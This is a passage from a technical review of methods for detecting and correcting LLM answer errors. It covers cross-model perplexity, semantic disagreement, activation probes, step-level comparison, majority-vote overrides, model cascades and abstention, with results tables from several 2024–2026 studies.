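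Gorbett and Jana tested seven models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. The table shows mean AUROC over pairs in which the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own token entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
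| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Asking the second model if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Comparing the two models' answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On MMLU, perplexity detected errors almost as well as comparing answers did. It did far worse on GSM8K, the only test with written reasoning. By the rough conversion, catching 80% of the errors on GSM8K would mean flagging about two thirds of the right answers with perplexity, but a sixth by comparing answers.

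Cross-model perplexity probably does worse because the second model reads the generator's working before it reaches the final number. If the working contains a mistake, the wrong number still follows from it and looks probable. A model that solves the problem itself never reads the flawed working. Part of the advantage of comparing answers comes from the second model's greater accuracy, since some second models solved 90% of the problems and so most of their answers were correct. But comparing answers also did better when the two models were close in accuracy. With OLMo-3-7B (84% accurate) as the generator and Qwen2.5-7B (90%) as the checker, comparing answers had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.74 for cross-model perplexity.

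The second model doesn't always have to be much stronger than the generator. On MMLU, the quality of the perplexity signal was not clearly related to the accuracy gap between the two models, and the best pair, with an AUROC of 0.90, was two 7-billion-parameter models from different families. On trivia, a larger gap helped, presumably because the second model must know facts that the first doesn't. The second model was at least as accurate as the generator in every pair, so the study did not test weaker checkers.

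### Comparing the meaning of several answers

A check can also use several answers from each model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, score the similarity s of two answers in meaning and compute two averages:

self-disagreement = average of 1 − s over pairs of the model's own answers

total disagreement = average of 1 − s over pairs of one own answer and one from another model

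Subtracting self-disagreement from total disagreement gives the cross-model part. Suppose a model always answers "1942", while three of four other models always answer "1941" and the fourth always answers "1942". With s = 1 for the same year and 0 for different years, self-disagreement is 0 and total disagreement is 0.75, so all of the disagreement is cross-model.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two answers from each of the five models gave a better error signal than ten answers from one model, so the improvement required no extra samples. The cross-model part separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly when a model's own answers agreed closely, which is when self-consistent errors occur.

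*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) calls a second model on only some questions, which cut computation by up to 28% while keeping 95% of the largest possible gain. Developers need labelled questions to set the method's thresholds. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, it calls the second model only when the first model's self-disagreement is intermediate. It therefore skips closely agreeing answers, on which Hamidieh and colleagues found the second model most informative. Skipping them can still make sense when computation is limited, because most such answers are right and each extra call finds few errors. However, more samples from the first model would never reveal those errors.

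### A probe on a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues built their cross-model probe to catch self-consistent errors. It combines an error score from the first model's activations, s₁, with one from a second model that reads the same answer, s₂:

final score = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

A larger λ gives the second model more weight.

If the first model's probe gives a score of s₁ = 0.2, the second model's probe gives s₂ = 0.9, and the second score has a weight of λ = 0.85, the final score is 0.795. The second model's probe can therefore trigger an alarm that the first model's probe would not.

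The choice of second model matters. The table shows AUROC for self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. Its own probe scored 0.825.

| Second model | λ | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The two 3-billion-parameter models did worse than the original probe on their own, but combining them with the probe still improved its results by one or two points, which suggests that they contributed different information. With the larger models, nearly all of the gain came from having a better reader. By the rough conversion, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879 lowers the share of right answers flagged from about 32% to 21% when the check catches 80% of these errors.

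Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they trained a classifier to find false claims among those that two models both accepted. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better model alone. Such classifiers also depended heavily on their training data. With one kind of probe, the mean AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to 0.64 on new ones, and the classifier did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests on new data. A probe should therefore be trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question it will be used on.

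### Contradictions between complementary claims

Two models can reveal a shared error even while they agree, if they also agree on something incompatible with it. Gorbett and colleagues turn this into a check that needs no labels:

1. Pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", the complement is "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two".
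2. Ask each model about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims.

Each model in such a pair has accepted the false claim, whichever claim that is. The share of these pairs, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is therefore a lower bound on false agreement. The bound holds even if the models' errors are not independent.

In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim, which exposes the contradiction. Counting the exposed contradictions therefore gives a lower bound of 6% on false agreement.

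The other 4 errors go undetected because the verdicts are consistent. A model that wrongly accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" gives one yes and one no, as a correct model would, so nobody can distinguish the two cases without knowing which claim is true. If both models accept the same single claim in another 84 of the 100 pairs, including these 4 errors, the false-agreement rate could be anywhere from 6% to 90% based on the verdicts alone. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can narrow this range without labels or further assumptions.

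The share of false agreement that the floor exposes depends on how often the models contradict themselves. In each cell of the table, the first figure is this share, and the second is the share in which both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. In the remaining cases, only one model contradicted itself.

| Source of the verdicts | Simple facts | Reading comprehension | Logical inference | Film reviews |
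|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 98% / 0% | 74% / 5% | 71% / 4% | 85% / 1% |
| Written answers, after removing excess "yes" verdicts | 78% / 1% | 33% / 29% | 30% / 27% | 45% / 17% |
| Mass-mean probes | 77% / 1% | 5% / 73% | 21% / 47% | 34% / 26% |

The high figures in the first row partly reflect the models' tendency to answer yes to everything. Developers usually prefer models that answer consistently, but the check is least effective at catching errors in these models. A low floor can mean that two models share few errors, or that their shared errors are consistent.

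If the two claims in a pair can't both be true, the check never produces a false alarm, although it doesn't show which claim is false. It can produce one if the claims only seem to conflict. In the problem about Henry's bike trip, a model is right to accept both "Henry stopped after 20 miles" and "Henry stopped 15 miles before the end", because he made both stops. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, while a developer would usually have to generate them.

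When both models accept a claim without contradiction, the probes' uncertainty is a weaker sign of error. Among the 10% of these claims on which the less certain probe was closest to changing its verdict, 23% were false, compared with 10% of claims picked for review at random.

### Finding the step where solutions part

The checks described so far apply to a whole answer or claim. Comparing reasoning paths step by step can also show where they disagree, which leaves a verifier less to check.

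Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) arrived at this idea in *Self-Contrast* after studying why models fail to correct themselves. GPT-3.5 got 317 GSM8K problems wrong at first. When it reviewed its own solutions, it corrected 48 of those errors but changed 52 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers had the model review each solution several times and examined its feedback. For 46.7% of the wrong solutions, the feedback was overconfident, stating that no change was needed, and for 45.7% it varied from one review to the next.

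Self-Contrast replaces the direct review with a comparison:

1. The model writes several prompts that approach the problem from different perspectives, usually four, and answers each one.
2. A clustering program groups similar solutions and keeps one from each group.
3. The model states where the remaining solutions differ and why.
4. It turns these differences into a checklist and revises the solutions until they agree.

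Self-Contrast changed only 11 right answers to wrong ones. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.6% to 84.4%, slightly above the 83.5% for a plain vote over eight samples, and used about as many model calls, 7.8 on average. The comparison probably favours Self-Contrast, because Zhang and colleagues ran everything at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little variety among the samples in a vote.

They also tested when a comparison helps, using 200 problems with prepared solutions. The model's accuracy was 70.1% after it reviewed a single wrong solution, 83.6% after it compared a wrong solution with a right one, and 75.5% after it compared two wrong solutions with different errors. When the two wrong solutions had similar errors, accuracy was 70.9%, almost the same as with no comparison. Step-level checks, like comparisons of final answers, are therefore poor at catching errors that the solutions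 share.

A more selective method appeared in October 2026. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, leave the vote in place unless there is specific evidence against a step that the winning answer depends on:

1. The generator samples three reasoning paths, and the most frequent answer wins. The earliest answer wins a tie.
2. The generator converts each path into a graph, in which each node is a quoted claim and the links record which claims support which.
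3. It aligns claims about the same quantity or fact, then lists the conflicts.
4. A larger verifier examines up to three conflicts. It works out the disputed fact from the question before comparing the two claims, without being told the vote or the candidates' final answers.
5. If it refutes a claim that supports the winning answer and backs one from a path with a different answer, the generator writes one new solution. Otherwise the vote stands.

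In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, 60 more leave, and then all the bees still outside come back. The three paths gave 90, 15 and 75, and the tie went to 90, which came from adding 30 and 60. The path that gave 75 had subtracted the 15 bees that had already returned, so its calculation was (30 − 15) + 60. The verifier supported the subtraction, and the new solution gave the correct answer, 75.

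This study's data also show how many false alarms disagreement among samples can cause. Qwen2.5-7B's three answers differed on 1,448 of 4,868 questions. Flagging those questions would have caught 57% of the vote's errors but also flagged 20% of its right answers. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures would have been 72% and 33%.

The verification stage removed most of these alarms. For Qwen, it led to a new solution on only 173 questions. Of the 119 answers that changed, 63 went from wrong to right, 29 went from right to wrong, and the rest stayed wrong. The method made fewer than 1% of right answers wrong, but it corrected fewer than 5% of wrong ones. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 72.1% to 72.7% for Qwen and from 66.2% to 66.6% for Llama.

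The graphs may contribute little to this gain. In a test on 160 questions, the vote answered 116 correctly, the full method 118 and a version without graphs 117. The verifier has 30 billion parameters, about four times as many as either generator, and none of the competing methods used it. Its greater ability could explain much of the improvement. Liu and colleagues report about 41 seconds of GPU time per question for Qwen, including the original three paths, but give no comparable figure for the vote alone.

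### When different wording looks like disagreement

Two answers can differ in form but mean the same thing. A program that compares text exactly treats "2/3" and "two thirds" as a disagreement, so the false-alarm rate depends partly on how the program matches answers.

Cross-model perplexity has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. If the second model assigns a high probability to "1941" and the generator outputs "in December 1941", the less probable wording raises the perplexity even though the answer is right. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this problem and consider cross-model entropy more robust to it.

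Wording may also explain one failure that Gorbett and Jana report. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia with a source text, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which means that right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. But cross-model entropy, computed from the same reading pass, reached 0.77, and Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse than the cross-model perplexity, at 0.30. Both results fit better with an effect of wording than with shared gaps in knowledge.

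Comparing meanings avoids many of these false alarms. Tan and colleagues counted two answers as matching if each implied the other, which handles most rewordings. This test can still separate two correct answers that differ in detail, because "December 1941" implies "1941" but "1941" does not imply "December 1941". A looser test would match that pair, but it could also match a correct answer with a vague or incomplete one.

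Comparing steps can cause further false alarms, because two correct solutions may calculate different intermediate quantities. Liu and colleagues therefore let the verifier label two claims as equivalent, or as not comparable because they concern different things, and neither label can trigger a correction. This safeguard still depends on the verifier's judgement, which can be wrong even when the conflict is real.

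One such failure involved a logic puzzle about whether dried Thai chilies are a product of a certain bakery. The premises imply that none of the bakery's products are spicy, but also that the chilies would be spicy if they were one of its products, so the correct answer is "false". Two of the three paths reached this answer, but the verifier missed the contradiction and accepted the third path's conclusion that there was too little information to decide. This changed the final answer from "false" to "uncertain".

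## When a disagreement should change the answer

Once a check has found a disagreement, a system has five choices.

| Choice | Errors it can fix | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the vote | None | A wrong vote stays wrong |
| Override it with another sampled answer | Wrong votes where some sample was right | It may replace a right answer |
| Draw more samples from the same model | Votes that went wrong by chance | An answer the model prefers wins again, even if it is wrong |
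| Call a stronger model | Also wrong votes where no sample was right | Cost, and the stronger model's own errors |
| Abstain | None, but the user doesn't receive the wrong answer | It also withholds right answers |

### Counting rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, define an override as any replacement of the plurality answer with a different one. It is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a regression if it does the reverse. Swapping one wrong answer for another has no effect on accuracy, so:

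change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / cases

Suppose two methods each run on 1,000 questions. The first makes 30 rescues and no regressions, and the second makes 130 rescues and 100 regressions. Both raise accuracy by three percentage points, but the second gets 100 questions wrong that the vote had answered correctly. If a regression counts twice as much as a rescue, the first method still scores 30, and the second scores −70.

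The second method's gain is also less certain. The standard error of the net count is roughly the square root of the total number of rescues and regressions, which is about 5 for the first method and 15 for the second. A net gain of 30 is therefore clear evidence of improvement for the first method but only borderline evidence for the second.

Published results can hide the same problem. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merges the steps of 12 reasoning paths into one graph and favours the answer whose steps the most paths share. Its average accuracy was 69.4%, against 69.0% for a plain vote. Across 4,857 cases, the method corrected 110 of the vote's wrong answers and replaced 91 of its right answers with wrong ones. The net gain of 19 has a standard error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

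### An experiment on competition mathematics

Ma and Zhang used 150 problems, 30 from each of five recent contests, and three open reasoning models: R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. The starting answer was a vote over 16 samples. The system then collected eight more answers and overrode the vote only if at least k of them agreed on the same alternative. The eight answers came from one of three sources:

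- more reasoning by the same model
- Python programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran
- reasoning by one of the other two models, called the helper

Repeating the vote with three sets of 16 samples gave 1,350 cases.

The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). A perfect selector couldn't have corrected the other 57%, which needed a new answer. Li and Long's MATH-500 figures, for votes over nine samples, imply that the correct answer was available in only about a quarter of the cases where the vote was wrong.

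The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each source and threshold. The helper rows average three pairs of models each.

| Source of the eight answers | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
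| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model overrode 1% of votes at k = 5 and none at k = 7 and above. When the vote was wrong, the new answers supported the same wrong answer 31% of the time, and 60% of the time they were too divided for any answer to reach five.

Executed programs did better. Per 100 cases, they made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions at k = 5, and 2.59 rescues and no regressions at k = 6. The absence of regressions at k = 6 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.67 at k = 5 represents nine cases, which may come from as few as three sets of programs, because all three repeats of a vote used the same set. Even if the 450 combinations of model and problem were independent, a true rate of about 0.7 regressions per 100 could still have produced none.

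Running the programs seems to matter. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their outputs instead produced no overrides. But the gain came from only five distinct questions, and a program that runs correctly can still solve the wrong problem.

### Why stricter agreement is not always better

Raising k can only remove overrides, so regressions can fall simply because the system changes fewer answers, even if the remaining overrides are no more reliable. With programs, rescues rose from about 56% of overrides at k = 5 to more than 90% at k = 8, but with more accurate helpers they fell from 84% at k = 7 to 54% at k = 8. Both trends are uncertain because the unanimous overrides occurred on only eight distinct questions for programs and five for these helpers.

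Strict thresholds also discard many useful corrections. Wrong votes tend to occur on hard problems, where a second source is less likely to give the same answer eight times. For 67% of wrong votes, at least one of the eight programs failed to produce a usable answer, which ruled out unanimity.

### The stronger model on its own

A helper can improve a weaker model's vote without making the combination worthwhile, because the helper alone may do just as well. R1-8B's vote was right 69.6% of the time. With Qwen3-30B as the helper and k = 5, accuracy rose by 14 points to 83.6%. But Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.2% with 16 samples, and 84.0% with only the eight samples that the combined system had already drawn from it. The 16 samples from R1-8B therefore used extra compute without measurably improving accuracy.

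The pair does worse in this comparison when the agreement threshold is stricter, because the system uses the weaker model's vote whenever the helper's answers miss the threshold. At k = 8, the pair scored only about 70%.

The most favourable pairing with a more accurate helper was gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B. At k = 5 it scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, with an interval from −0.7 to +4.4. Combining models of similar strength may help a little, but this experiment doesn't show that it does. Ma and Zhang recommend trying the more accurate model directly before adding overrides to a weaker one.

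### How strong the evidence against a vote must be

A vote is itself evidence, so a verifier that contradicts it has to be reliable enough to outweigh it. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, turn this into a test. In votes over four samples on GSM8K, an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time, an answer with two votes 51.1%, and an answer with three votes 77.8%. The verifier's approval has to outweigh this difference in odds, so the test allows an override if:

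true-accept rate / false-accept rate > odds for the majority answer / odds for the minority answer

The ratio must exceed 32.4 to overturn a 3–1 vote and 9.7 to overturn a 2–1–1 vote. In a tie, a ratio above 1 is enough.

These thresholds are higher than necessary. Two different answers can't both be right, so evidence for the minority answer is also evidence against the majority answer. When this is included, a ratio of about 77.8 / 9.7 = 8 would make the minority answer more probable in a 3–1 split.

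Small models checking their own samples had a ratio of 1.6 on GSM8K, below even the lower threshold. Across three maths benchmarks, their overrides produced 79 rescues and 157 regressions in 2,918 cases. With the same prompt and the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the ratio was between 11.8 and 48.9, with 148 rescues and 4 regressions. That prompt required the checker to fill in a structured form about each solution. When gpt-oss-120b could reason freely instead, its overrides produced 264 rescues and 6 regressions.

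Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b answers the questions on its own. Given Ma and Zhang's results, it might have beaten every combination. Half of the problems were altered versions, included only if gpt-oss-120b had solved them, although the gains held on the unaltered half.

Close votes take less evidence to overturn, so some systems intervene only on those. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) considers an odd-sized panel of judges that votes on whether a solution is correct. Replacing one judge's verdict can change the result only if the margin is a single vote. On programming tasks with seven judges, calling a verifier for 16.2% of the queries raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

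Restricting overrides to close votes doesn't make a weak verifier useful. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plan disaster-response workflows from 26 software tools. A verifier that chose among the three leading plans corrected the vote in 90 cases but replaced a correct plan with a wrong one in 175. Most correct votes had wide margins, and most of the harm occurred there, so limiting overrides to close votes removed much of it. But even the best limit, chosen after seeing the results, gained only four cases out of 1,647. When the researchers set the limit using the other runs, there was a net loss of one case.

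### Methods that accept minority answers

Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, keep the vote as the default and look for further evidence from the same model. After 24 ordinary samples, the model solves the problem again in two ways. In "framed" attempts it first states how it interprets the question, and in "guided" attempts it receives the interpretation behind one of the two leading answers as a hypothesis. With b, f and g for the ordinary, framed and guided counts, and subscripts 1 and 2 for the leading answer and the runner-up, the score is:

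Δ = ln[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f · ln[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g · ln[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)]

The weights r_f and r_g are the fractions of framed and guided attempts that gave either of the two answers. The runner-up wins if Δ is positive.

In one of the paper's examples, 24 ordinary samples favoured the leading answer by 18 to 4, while 24 framed attempts favoured the runner-up by 13 to 8 and four guided attempts favoured it by 4 to 0. This gave Δ = −1.34 + 0.39 + 1.61 = 0.66, so the runner-up won, and it was the correct answer. The four guided attempts counted for more than the 24 ordinary samples, even though the model had seen a suggested interpretation before making the guided attempts.

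Across three models and three maths benchmarks, the method made 168 overrides, including 78 rescues and 35 regressions. Cai and colleagues also report many methods that failed. In one, the model reviewed disputed questions and the system accepted any changed answer, which led to 4 rescues and 150 regressions. Increasing the number of ordinary samples from 24 to 56 on GSM8K didn't help either, leaving accuracy unchanged for one model and lowering it by 0.15 and 0.38 points for the other two.

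*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to decide when a minority is right. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions, debated for two rounds and voted. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. The classifier, a set of decision trees, used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and how often each side's reasoning was endorsed. It corrected 39 wrong majority answers and overturned 9 right ones, whereas GPT-4o, reading the same debates, corrected 70 and overturned 94.

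Those regression counts may be somewhat too high. For a rule that always sides with the minority, the study counts every split where the minority was wrong as a regression, 511 in all. In some of those splits both answers were probably wrong, so overriding the vote would do no harm. The classifier's gain may also be too high, because the researchers tuned a separate threshold for each dataset on the same labelled cases they used to report results. With one threshold for all datasets, the gain fell from 1.7 to 1.1 points.

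The table compares the methods that report both counts.

| Method | Cases | Rescues | Regressions | Net per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Zhang, programs at k = 6 | 1,350 | 35 | 0 | +2.6 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, stronger checker, structured form | 2,918 | 148 | 4 | +4.9 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, self-check | 2,918 | 79 | 157 | −2.7 |
| He and colleagues, classifier | 1,754 | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
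| He and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge | 1,754 | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, added evidence | 6,267 | 78 | 35 | +0.7 |
| Parulekar and colleagues, merged steps | 4,857 | 110 | 91 | +0.4 |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, workflow verifier | 1,647 | 90 | 175 | −5.2 |

The tasks and models differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a method can rescue many answers and still lower accuracy.

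Some studies report only how often a method recovers correct answers that were outvoted. *PoTRE* (2026) reports a recovery rate of 22% to 41%, measured only on tasks where the vote was wrong, so the rate excludes cases where the method replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Such losses offset most of the gains for a learned selector in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026). On 141 GSM8K questions where correct samples were in the minority, the selector was right 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. On 331 questions where they were in the majority, the selector was right 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%. Compared with the vote, the selector gained about 27 questions in the first group and lost about 23 in the second.

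Trained aggregators read all the candidates and can write a new answer instead of only selecting one. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. With eight solutions per problem from AIME 2025, it scored 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for a vote. Training only on cases where the vote was wrong gave 46.1%, and training on every case, most of them with a correct vote, gave 46.7%. The best result came from training on one case with a correct vote for every two with a wrong one.

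Zhao and colleagues report the largest gains where few solutions agreed, and accuracy about equal to the vote's where many did. Equal accuracy could mean that the aggregator left those votes alone, or that it corrected about as many wrong answers as it introduced. They don't count these changes, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

A later design also addresses the shortage of correct candidates. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains a single model to write the candidates and combine them. Training rewards the set of candidates if at least one is correct, which encourages variety, and separately rewards a correct final answer.

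### Passing disputed questions to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a more expensive one if the cheap model's samples disagree. Compared with using the cheap model alone, accuracy changes by the share of questions passed on times the difference between the two models' accuracies on those questions. If the system passes on 30% of questions, and the cheap model would get 40% of them right while the expensive one gets 60%, accuracy rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points.

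Ding simulated such a cascade with the GPT-4.1 family. These accuracies appear to average GPQA and AIME:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1-nano | 0.30 |
| Always GPT-4.1-mini | 0.40 |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 0.33 |
| Cascade based on agreement | 0.30–0.36 |
| Random routing | 0.30–0.34 |
| Perfect routing | 0.44 |

Agreement provided some useful information, since the cascade's best result beat random routing. But the cascade sent disputed questions to GPT-4.1, which was less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini, so always using GPT-4.1-mini worked better. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that the most expensive model is the most accurate. This result is little evidence about cascades in which the larger model is better on the disputed questions.

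### Rejecting the candidates or giving no answer

A system can reject all its candidates and try again. *GRACE* (2026) does this for questions about data tables, with four candidates per attempt. At least one candidate was correct in 204 of 263 selection decisions, and the selector chose a correct one in 176 of those 204 (86.3%). In the other 59 decisions, every candidate was wrong, so rejecting them was the only useful option. Across all 263 decisions, the selector chose a correct candidate 66.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for a vote.

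If trying again would take too much computation or is unlikely to help, the system can abstain. Researchers judge abstention by risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong, and by the share of questions answered. The second measure is usually called coverage, but "answer rate" avoids confusion with the coverage of a set of samples.

Cai and colleagues trained an encoder on a model's activations to rank GSM8K answers by how likely they were to be wrong, then withheld the riskiest. The last two columns show their results converted to counts per 1,000 questions.

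| Answer rate | Risk | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8% | 58 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.1% | 33 | 175 |
| 60% | 1.9% | 11 | 354 |
| 50% | 1.2% | 6 | 448 |

Answering only half the questions cuts the risk by almost four fifths, but it withholds 448 right answers to avoid 52 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 8.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

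The same encoder did not help correct answers. When the researchers used it to choose which answers the model should review, accepting the reviewed answers led to 46 regressions and no rescues. A signal can therefore be good enough for deciding when to abstain and still be useless for overriding answers, because abstaining doesn't require a better answer.

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). With c = 4, the cutoff is 80%. The share of sampled paths that agree can be a very poor estimate of that probability. In Ding's audit, 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong. At that error rate, with c = 4 and a right answer worth 1 point, a system would lose an average of 4 × 0.48 − 0.52 = 1.4 points per answer.

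Abstaining whenever samples disagree also does not catch unanimous errors. Agrawal and colleagues found that all four samples agreed on only about 10% of maths questions from JEEBench, a set drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and 46% of those unanimous answers were wrong.
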